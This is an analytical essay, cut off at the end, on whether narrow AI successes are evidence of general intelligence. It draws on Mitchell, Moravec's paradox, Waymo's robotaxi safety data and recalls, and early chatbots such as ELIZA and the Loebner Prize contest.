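Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists systems that people have announced as first steps towards general AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She goes beyond warning about early success and denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises the view she rejects as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain.

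Mitchell, like Dreyfus, argues that common sense breaks the continuum. Common sense includes basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. She also points to shortcut learning, in which a system finds statistical patterns that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a program might learn that photographs with blurred backgrounds usually contain animals. It would do well on similar photographs without having learned what an animal is, and more of the same training could improve its test scores without fixing this.

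Her complaint about names affects premise 1. Researchers often name a test after the ability they hope it measures, such as "reading comprehension". A program that beats the average human score has only succeeded at choosing answers to a particular set of questions, but journalists report that computers read better than people. Someone who states premise 1 as "the system succeeds at reading" has already assumed most of the conclusion.

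Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* in a forum discussion started by Eevee (2021). He found her continuum argument too brief to evaluate properly, and he agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it was capable of few-shot learning. A user could show the model a few examples of a new task in the prompt, such as three sentences rewritten in a certain style, and it would often do the next one correctly without retraining.

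This is a serious objection, because learning from a few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Mitchell could answer that the examples only help the model find a skill it had already learned from its training data. Rewritten sentences are common on the web, so success at rewriting doesn't show which of them is right. Success at a task whose rules someone invented after the model was trained would be much better evidence for Ngo. The continuum may also exist only for some systems. Decades of better chess programs brought nobody closer to a program that could answer questions about Frisbees, while language models trained to predict text turned out to do many other tasks.

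*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021) gives a deliberately rough estimate that a chess program has 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1 percent. In orders of magnitude, GPT-3 is closer to 100 percent than to the chess program, since it is two away from 100 percent and three away from the chess program. By subtraction, however, it is 99 points from 100 percent and about one point from the chess program. The comparison in orders of magnitude depends on whether going from 1 to 10 percent is about as hard as going from 10 to 100, which is the point in dispute.

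### Moravec's paradox

A chess grandmaster can put the pieces back in the box, a task people find too easy to mention. A chess program can't do this without a fairly good robot. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

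His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that the parts of the brain that sense and move evolved over about a billion years, while conscious reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People are so good at seeing and walking that they don't notice how much work it takes, but they notice every step of a long calculation. They therefore judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them.

The paradox explains why the inference from A to B can fail even when B looks easier. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, either then or soon afterwards. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated what happens in that second. A driver who sees a man at the kerb glance over his shoulder knows at once that the man may step out, without being able to explain how they know. Tasks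 like this may be one reason forecasts for self-driving cars were so far off. Mitchell also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is much harder for AI than Go, although researchers at DeepMind had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains".

But the paradox is only a generalization about which tasks have been hard so far. Mitchell lists holding a conversation among the things that come easily to people but turned out to be among the hardest for machines, and chatbots now do it fluently. Ngo pointed out that the paradox "also cuts the other way," so if chess and Go were easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another participant, Bill Benzon, replied that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. AI has since become much better at mathematics, so Ngo's suggestion seems right about that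 subject at least. Benzon's distinction still helps explain why games suit machines unusually well.

### Failures that mislead

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone described the converse error of inferring from a failed test that the competence is missing. Psychologists know that a child may understand something and still fail a test of it because the instructions are confusing.

Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often ignore such obstacles. An image classifier can mistake a school bus for something else after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to see. People aren't fooled partly because their eyes can't detect the change. The test therefore partly compares eyes with cameras, and the mistake doesn't by itself show that the classifier never knew what a bus was. He wanted researchers to put people and machines under the same constraints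 before judging what either one knows.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use case studies in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* to show how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of such experiments. In one case study, they found that feedback mechanisms may not be necessary for a kind of visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions. A machine that lacks something people use may still be able to do the task another way.

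Differences in what people and machines know can also distort a comparison. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of software that finds pedestrians in street scenes, which can learn to tell a pedestrian from a street sign without being able to read the sign. A human driver gets tired, and also can't set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave. If the driver does better, it might be because they see better or because they can guess where a pedestrian is likely to be.

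Researchers can use the same method to check a suspicious success or a suspicious failure. They remove the shortcut they think the program is using, or the irrelevant detail they think is making it fail, and see whether the result changes. The task itself has to stay the same.

Firestone's argument doesn't excuse every failure. Suppose low sun blinds a robotaxi's cameras and the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. The car may be very good at recognising pedestrians, and an engineer trying to improve it should look at the cameras first. But the pedestrian was in danger whatever the cause, so the company shouldn't run the car in low sun until the problem is fixed.

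### System, method and pace

People who say that a narrow success will "transfer" may mean that the same system can do other tasks. Or they may mean only that the same method could produce other systems for those tasks, or that the success shows how fast the field is moving. These claims need different evidence, and Google DeepMind's Go programs help separate them.

AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 but couldn't play chess. DeepMind developed its method into AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and then MuZero, which learned all three without being given the rules, as well as dozens of Atari video games. Although the method worked across all these games, DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each one, and the version that had learned chess couldn't play an Atari game.

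*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* argues that this history shows narrow success can generalize, because solving one problem opened up a whole class of similar ones. That is true, but the class is limited. All these games have a score and allow unlimited practice with almost no consequences for failure, whereas a car can't learn about crashes by having millions of them on real streets. MuZero's record is good evidence about other tasks that a computer can simulate accurately, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

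To test whether a system transfers, researchers have to leave it unchanged and give it a new task. Chollet adds that the task should also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise have written a rule for it in advance. Closely related tasks are useful too. *PotARCin* (2026) uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test Chollet designed, to check whether a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule can reuse it in similar applications. A robotaxi company could run the same software in a second city, with safety drivers but no new training, and count how often the drivers intervene. Because the model doesn't change between tasks in few-shot learning, this standard counts it as transfer by the system, and therefore as better evidence of general competence than anything MuZero did.

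If the company instead spends a year mapping the second city and retraining the software, success there shows that its method transfers. The amount of work each new city takes is then the useful evidence. If the first took 1,000 staff-months, the second 900 and the third 850, the company is mostly starting again each time. If the third took 50, much of what it learned is carrying over. An assessment also has to count the failures, since companies tend to announce the cities and tasks where a method worked and say little about the others.

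Evidence about pace is separate, because a field can move quickly even if none of its systems transfer. Engineers who could build a new narrow system every week would soon automate a lot of work. The general intelligence would belong to the engineers, as Chollet says of the people who make a chess program. This could change if AI does more of the engineering.

A single success, even an impressive one, shows little about the pace of progress. Brooks pointed out that the breakthrough in deep learning took thirty years and that nobody predicted when it would come. He saw no law governing how often such breakthroughs happen. A series of results on fixed tasks is better evidence, and METR's time horizons now provide one that didn't exist when he wrote. It also helps to know what produced the improvement. If each gain needed ten times as much computing power as the last, the trend will continue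 only as long as somebody keeps funding such increases.

Written forecasts are also useful because others can score them. In the same forum discussion as Ngo, the user lukeprog complained that sceptics such as Mitchell and Marcus gave only qualitative arguments, so he couldn't tell whether they expected slower progress than the people who had published numbers. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to a company that calls its product a first step without saying when it expects to take the next one.

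A trend can end even after holding perfectly for years. Brooks once used the storage on a $400 iPod to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod on sale that year had 128. By 2007 an iPod could already hold most people's entire music collection, so customers had stopped asking for more, which no one could have learned from the five yearly figures alone.

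## What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars are probably the best test of the argument from narrow success. Engineers had impressive results under limited conditions twenty years ago, companies then made forecasts with specific dates, and enough cars now run without drivers to check those forecasts against what happened.

### From the desert to Phoenix

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. None finished, and the best got about 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and share the streets with cars driven by professionals. Six driverless vehicles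 finished the course of about 60 miles.

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with engineers from those teams. Within about two years, the team met an early goal of driving ten 100-mile routes in California without a person stepping in. Driverless rides for the public took far longer. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reports that the project, by then called Waymo, opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. By autumn 2026 it was running in 14 cities.

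Forecasters expected much faster progress. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for taxi services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had no driverless service in 2020, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture in 2022. Even Waymo's fleet is far smaller than the one Musk predicted. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company's November 2026 recall covered over 4,400 cars, less than half of one percent of a million.

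Brin was wrong by only about three years if a service in part of one city counts. The forecasts of large fleets were much further off, and success under limited conditions is weakest as evidence about scale. A vehicle could win the 2007 race by driving 60 miles properly. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with an injury about once every 265,000 miles, so a taxi fleet that matched them would have to average more than 4,000 times the length of the race between such crashes. Anyone who took the race as proof that taxis were close committed the first-step fallacy. But the race was a step toward the taxis, since some of the same engineers later built them with the help of machine-learning methods that they didn't have in 2007.

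Most companies that tried to develop self-driving cars did not succeed. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a state permit to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Waymo is a survivor, so its record is a poor guide to what a typical company with the same early promise achieved.

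### Crashes on ordinary city streets

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement, provides the best independent evidence on Waymo's safety. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report far more than ordinary drivers do. Until 2025, a company had to report even a robotaxi scraping its underside on the way into a car park. About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

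Teoh and colleagues started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded incidents where the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted crashes where an airbag had gone off, because that means a hard impact and an expensive repair, but not those where someone complained of pain but left the scene. They found that 22 percent of the crashes met this standard. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them in driverless operation.

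Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles over the period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. That rate is 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years, which works out to about 4 per million. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

The filter depends on judgement, but it would take many errors to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 police-reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly discarded two for every one they kept. The comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes every crash that a reasonable person would report, while the human count includes only those that people did report.

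Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026, excluding freeways. The company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it lets anyone download the data behind them, and its figure for injury crashes is almost the same as the IIHS figure.

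| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate that Waymo uses | Difference, Waymo's figures | Difference in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | Not included |

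Waymo's crash rate doesn't vary much between cities, but the human rate varies more than threefold, so the size of Waymo's advantage in each city depends heavily on how often human drivers crash there.

Waymo's biggest advantage over human drivers is in San Francisco by the company's figures, but the IIHS figures show a fairly small one there. The two sets count different crashes over different years, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, and crashes are generally more common in the denser parts of a city. Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage. Waymo's adjustment is sensible, since a taxi in the city centre faces harder driving conditions than a commuter on the edge of town. It also makes Waymo look better, but the company's cars still do better than human drivers in San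 Francisco without it. The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from a small sample, and Waymo's results over 21 million miles there since then suggest it was due to chance.

"Human drivers" here means everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving an old car with poor brakes. A careful driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than the general population of vehicles, and 90 percent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has comparable data for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

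None of this applies to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla doesn't, so nobody can calculate a rate from the four low-speed Cybercab crashes in its Austin robotaxi service. The IIHS filter might well have removed all four. Waymo also reports many minor crashes, and in 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

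Tesla's four low-speed crashes in a few weeks don't show whether its cars are dangerous or safe. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is about three injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a new fleet would have to drive about 920,000 miles there without an injury crash before its owner could be 95 percent confident that its injury crash rate was lower than that of human drivers.

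### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much from the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

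e^(−*rn*).

The probability of no deaths falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3.0. At the average American driver's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human average. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

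Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly this distance, but that is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another of them. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the national death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was not at fault. With one death, the test requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million.

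The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers country roads and freeways as well as city streets, while Waymo's published miles are all on city streets. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. Suppose two cars, only one of them from the fleet under study, each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles for traffic as a whole, but one crash in 100 miles for the fleet. In this example, a fleet that drove exactly as well as everyone else would look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this problem in its injury figures by counting crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with. It says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

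Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below some limit. To measure it to within 20 percent, a company would have to record about 96 deaths, because the percentage margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, over thirty times Waymo's total.

Simulation is one way around the problem. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars don't make the mistakes that usually kill people, such as speeding or looking at a phone. But a set of human crashes can't include crashes caused by mistakes that only a machine would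 make. Together with the fall in serious injuries, the simulations make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people per mile than average drivers do, though the miles driven don't prove it on their own.

### School buses

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early.

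According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars were already designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, so it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Police issued 12 citations, but no car hit anyone. By 17 November, Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for the bus took priority.

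In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

The episode is a reason not to treat 271.3 million miles as the record of one driver. A human driver who has stopped correctly for school buses for ten years will probably do so next week. An update meant to improve something else made all of Waymo's cars worse at this at once. Waymo mostly pools miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the next version,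 whose performance depends on how well Waymo tests each release.

### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As a first repair, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the accident to keep the cars away from faster roads where floods were likely. In the driving standard's terms, it shrank the operational design domain (ODD). When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

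Shrinking the ODD was the right thing to do because it protected people immediately, but it didn't make the cars any better at handling floods. Someone who looked only at the crash rate couldn't tell this change from a software fix that made the cars stop at deep water. A company can improve its record by avoiding the conditions its cars handle badly, so a good record has to come with a description of the conditions the company has excluded.

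Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with water. One drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the opposite mistake in November. During heavy rain, cars blocked intersections because they couldn't or wouldn't drive through the water, until Waymo suspended service in San Francisco. A good driver has to distinguish water that is safe to drive through from water that isn't, which is difficult.

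### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on city streets. Its cars had trouble with roadworks on freeways, even though freeways look easier in some ways because they have few pedestrians and no junctions with traffic lights.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first round of incidents. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way, partly because the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise roadworks better and slow down in them, and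 began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, at least eight of them between 1 October and 6 November by Wilkins's count. On 6 November Waymo changed the software to keep cars away from such lanes, but within days three more drove past cones into lanes closed for construction. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these latest events, so injury figures would not have revealed the problem even if they had covered freeways.

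The cars also struggled with directions from people. A second recall in November followed a crash in which a Waymo was obeying a police officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this by 6 November.

### Help from people who aren't in the car

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can contact a remote worker for more information. The software still drives, so the driving system remains Level 4. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice.

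Remote help makes the safety record harder to interpret. The record reflects the work of both the cars and the staff, and Waymo's safety figures don't show how often the cars ask for help or what they would have done without it. The crash rate could be the same whether a car asks once every thousand miles or on every trip, but in the second case the staff would be doing a significant part of the thinking, and the software would be much less competent.

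Staff can also make mistakes. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote worker had given it a wrong answer.

A more serious weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights in much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but it sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this first. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. Head Topics reported that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended the service and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts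 so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay.

This kind of help breaks down suddenly because the cars are most likely to need it when something unusual affects the whole city, and there are then too few people to provide it. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each car needs help every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. About 17 workers can keep up. If a power cut makes every car need help every ten minutes, the city needs 200. Human drivers don't have this problem because each one can judge what to do at a junction.

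Some of Waymo's fixes have also relied on people. The June freeway remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. This may well be the safest arrangement, but it adds human work while the automation level stays at 4. California now regulates that work more closely. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards for remote staff, as well as emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

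### What a new city takes

Before Waymo opens its service in a new city, it maps the streets in detail. Specialists then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. Next, the cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel, then invited members of the public, and finally everyone. In Dallas, the step from invited riders to everyone took six months, from February to August 2026, according to Waymo. Even then, the service didn't include freeways, which needed their own tests without a driver.

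California requires some of this by law. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under rules the state approved in April 2026, a company must drive light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a service. By the same formula as before, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above about 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the average human rate in Waymo's cities. That is enough distance to find common faults but far too little to show that a car is safe. This may be why the state also asks for a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe.

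Waymo's crash rates are so similar across five cities that something must be carrying over from one city to the next. The pace of expansion suggests the same. The first city, Phoenix, took 11 years from the start of the project, the next three took four years, and Waymo was preparing four at once in July 2026. If each city had needed as much work as Phoenix, Waymo could not have expanded this fast without an enormous increase in staff. But Waymo doesn't publish how many staff-months each city takes, and its budget has grown, so nobody outside the company can say how much the work per city has fallen.

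Waymo's safety process may carry over to new areas more than its driving system does. Waymo argues that its results so far build confidence in the process, and that the process will give similar results elsewhere. This claim is modest and the record supports it fairly well, but it is different from claiming that a car could drive as safely in an unfamiliar city, without a map or any testing, as it does in Phoenix. Quartz (2026) cites critics of the data who point out that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

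Freeways show the limits of transfer more clearly. They were in the same metropolitan areas as the city streets, under the same traffic laws, and the cars had driven tens of millions of miles nearby. Nearly all of a person's skill at noticing a row of cones on a city street would carry over to a freeway. Waymo's software needed two rounds of repairs in 2026 for closed lanes alone, and the cars are off the freeways again. Transfer between two cities seems to have been easier than transfer between two kinds of road in the same city. However, the freeway problems are known from individual incidents, and no freeway crash rate has been published yet to compare with the city one.

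Even less is known about how Waymo's cars perform in snow. Its five-city data contain no appreciable snowfall, so the 82 percent reduction is not evidence of their safety in those conditions. Snow hides lane markings, changes the shape of the kerb and makes braking distances much longer. Denver, one of the four cities Waymo was preparing in July, should provide better evidence, but slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that it beats the average human injury rate, a fleet needs to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash. If 2 percent of its Denver miles are in snow, Waymo would have to drive 40 million miles in the city, nearly twice its total for Austin. The distance would be somewhat shorter if the comparison were with human drivers in snow, because they crash more often in it.

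Newer systems rely more on learning and less on maps. Wayve, a London company, trains a neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions without a detailed map of the streets, and says its system can drive in cities where the company collected no training data. If so, this is much closer to transfer by the system than anything in Waymo's record, because the software stays the same while the city changes. Waymo has also moved towards large learned models and says its newest driving system adapts to new cities and to a different make of car.

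These claims are plausible and concern the right kind of test, but the evidence for Wayve's so far comes mostly from drives with a person ready to take over. Driving a hundred miles in an unfamiliar city without an intervention is a good demonstration, but it rules out only rates above about one intervention every 33 miles. Human drivers go 265,000 miles between injury crashes. Although most interventions wouldn't have prevented a crash, a supervised tour of many cities can't show that the supervisor is unnecessary in any of them. To support such claims, a company would have to publish every intervention, the distance and the conditions, including for the drives that went badly.

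### Beyond driving

Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of over 300 human lifetimes. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps fifty hours and can then drive in another city, on a freeway and, less confidently, in snow. Waymo's cars are safer than the teenager on the streets where they operate. But Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and by that definition the teenager is still far ahead, though people also start with years of experience of objects, weather and each other.

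That experience matters in some cases where the cars fail. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a California practice in which a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. The first time Hogan encountered this, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because a police officer swerving with the lights on presumably doesn't want anyone to overtake. A Waymo in the same position tried to get past. Hogan had no more practice at this manoeuvre than the car did, but he understood something about police officers that he could have learned without ever having driven.

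One incident doesn't prove that the software lacks this kind of understanding. Waymo may fix the problem by adding the manoeuvre to its training, which would improve the cars' driving without necessarily improving their understanding of the police. The crash figures don't show whether the software has that understanding or has only learned particular manoeuvres. They are even weaker evidence of competence at anything other than driving, because every mile, in every city, tested only driving.

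## What chatbots show

A chatbot's success in conversation depends on operating conditions, as a self-driving car's success does, but they are easier to overlook than geographic limits on where a car can drive. They include the role the program plays, the questions people happen to ask, how long they have, and whether they supply the facts the program needs. Success at conversation still looks like much better evidence of general competence than success at driving around Phoenix, because a conversation can turn to almost anything. The mathematician Alan Turing relied on this breadth in 1950, when he proposed treating a machine as intelligent if a judge couldn't tell it from a person in typed conversation.

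### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program at MIT that replied to typed sentences mostly by rearranging them. It worked in four steps:

1. It scanned the sentence for keywords. Some had a rank, and the highest-ranked one usually determined the reply.
2. It compared the sentence with templates attached to that keyword until one fitted, which split the sentence into parts.
3. It put some of those parts into a stock reply, exchanging "I" and "you".
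4. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on", or returned to an earlier remark that it had stored.

Suppose a user typed "It seems that you hate me" to ELIZA. One template for the keyword "you" matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The reply was "What makes you think I", followed by whatever had stood between "you" and "me", followed by "you". ELIZA would then print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule didn't depend on the meaning of "hate", so "It seems that you grommet me" would have produced "What makes you think I grommet you".

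The keywords' ranks could make ELIZA's replies seem perceptive. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" could be keywords, but "everybody" ranked higher, so ELIZA could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". People who say "everybody" often do have someone in mind. But it was Weizenbaum who knew this, and he had written it into the rules.

ELIZA's best-known rules made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist, a role chosen because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. A travel agent who said the same thing would seem not to know what a boat was. ELIZA's users likewise assumed there was understanding behind its replies, and some were very hard to convince that it wasn't human.

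Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what they heard. He didn't think keeping a conversation going was a good test. ELIZA discarded nearly everything its users typed, so a man could tell it he was unmarried and later complain about his wife, and it wouldn't detect the contradiction.

### The Loebner contest

In November 1991, a contest at Boston's Computer Museum offered the first Loebner Prize and was billed as the first real Turing test. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers knew that no program of the time had any chance of passing the test as Turing described it, so they added two rules. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, which the program or hidden person had chosen beforehand. The judges, members of the public with no special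 knowledge of computers, had to talk naturally and avoid "trickery or guile".

Equipment failures left six programs and two people in the contest, with about seven minutes for each conversation. Ten judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the programs ended and the people began. On average, both people ranked above every program, but five of the ten judges put the winning program on the human side of the line.

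The winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is really a style. Its methods were much like ELIZA's, and it often repeated a judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly. A judge could take this for whimsy, though it would have looked like a malfunction on any other topic. An earlier program, PARRY, had benefited in the same way from playing a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, because real patients also gave irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum parodied this result by simulating a patient who never responds, using a typewriter that wasn't connected to a computer.

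Three judges mistook the woman who discussed Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Shieber argues that the two rules removed what Turing's test was meant to probe. Turing reasoned that people show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine whose conversation nobody can distinguish from a person's has shown intelligence too. This depends on the judge being free to ask about anything. If a judge can move from Shakespeare to arithmetic and then ask how to comfort a friend, a program that relies on prepared tricks will soon fail. Once the topic and the style of questioning are fixed, a program can succeed by methods that would fail outside those limits, and Turing's conclusion no longer follows.

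He also doubted that anyone could apply the rules consistently. When the topic was Washington, DC, "Are there many marmosets in the Washington zoo?" seemed a natural question, while "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" seemed odd. One referee thought even the zoo question was off topic.

Restricting a chatbot to one topic simplifies its task much less than restricting a car to one city simplifies driving. An ordinary conversation about Washington can involve zoos, crime, food or architecture. Shieber compares the restriction to limiting a calculating machine to multiplying even numbers, which would make it no easier to build. The 1991 rules helped the programs mainly by stopping judges from exposing them.

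The contest later dropped the topic rule, but programs kept playing characters with an excuse for their limitations. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. At a separate event in 2014, the program Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was human, according to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016). This technically met the threshold in Turing's prediction that, by 2000, an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

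### The 2025 Turing test

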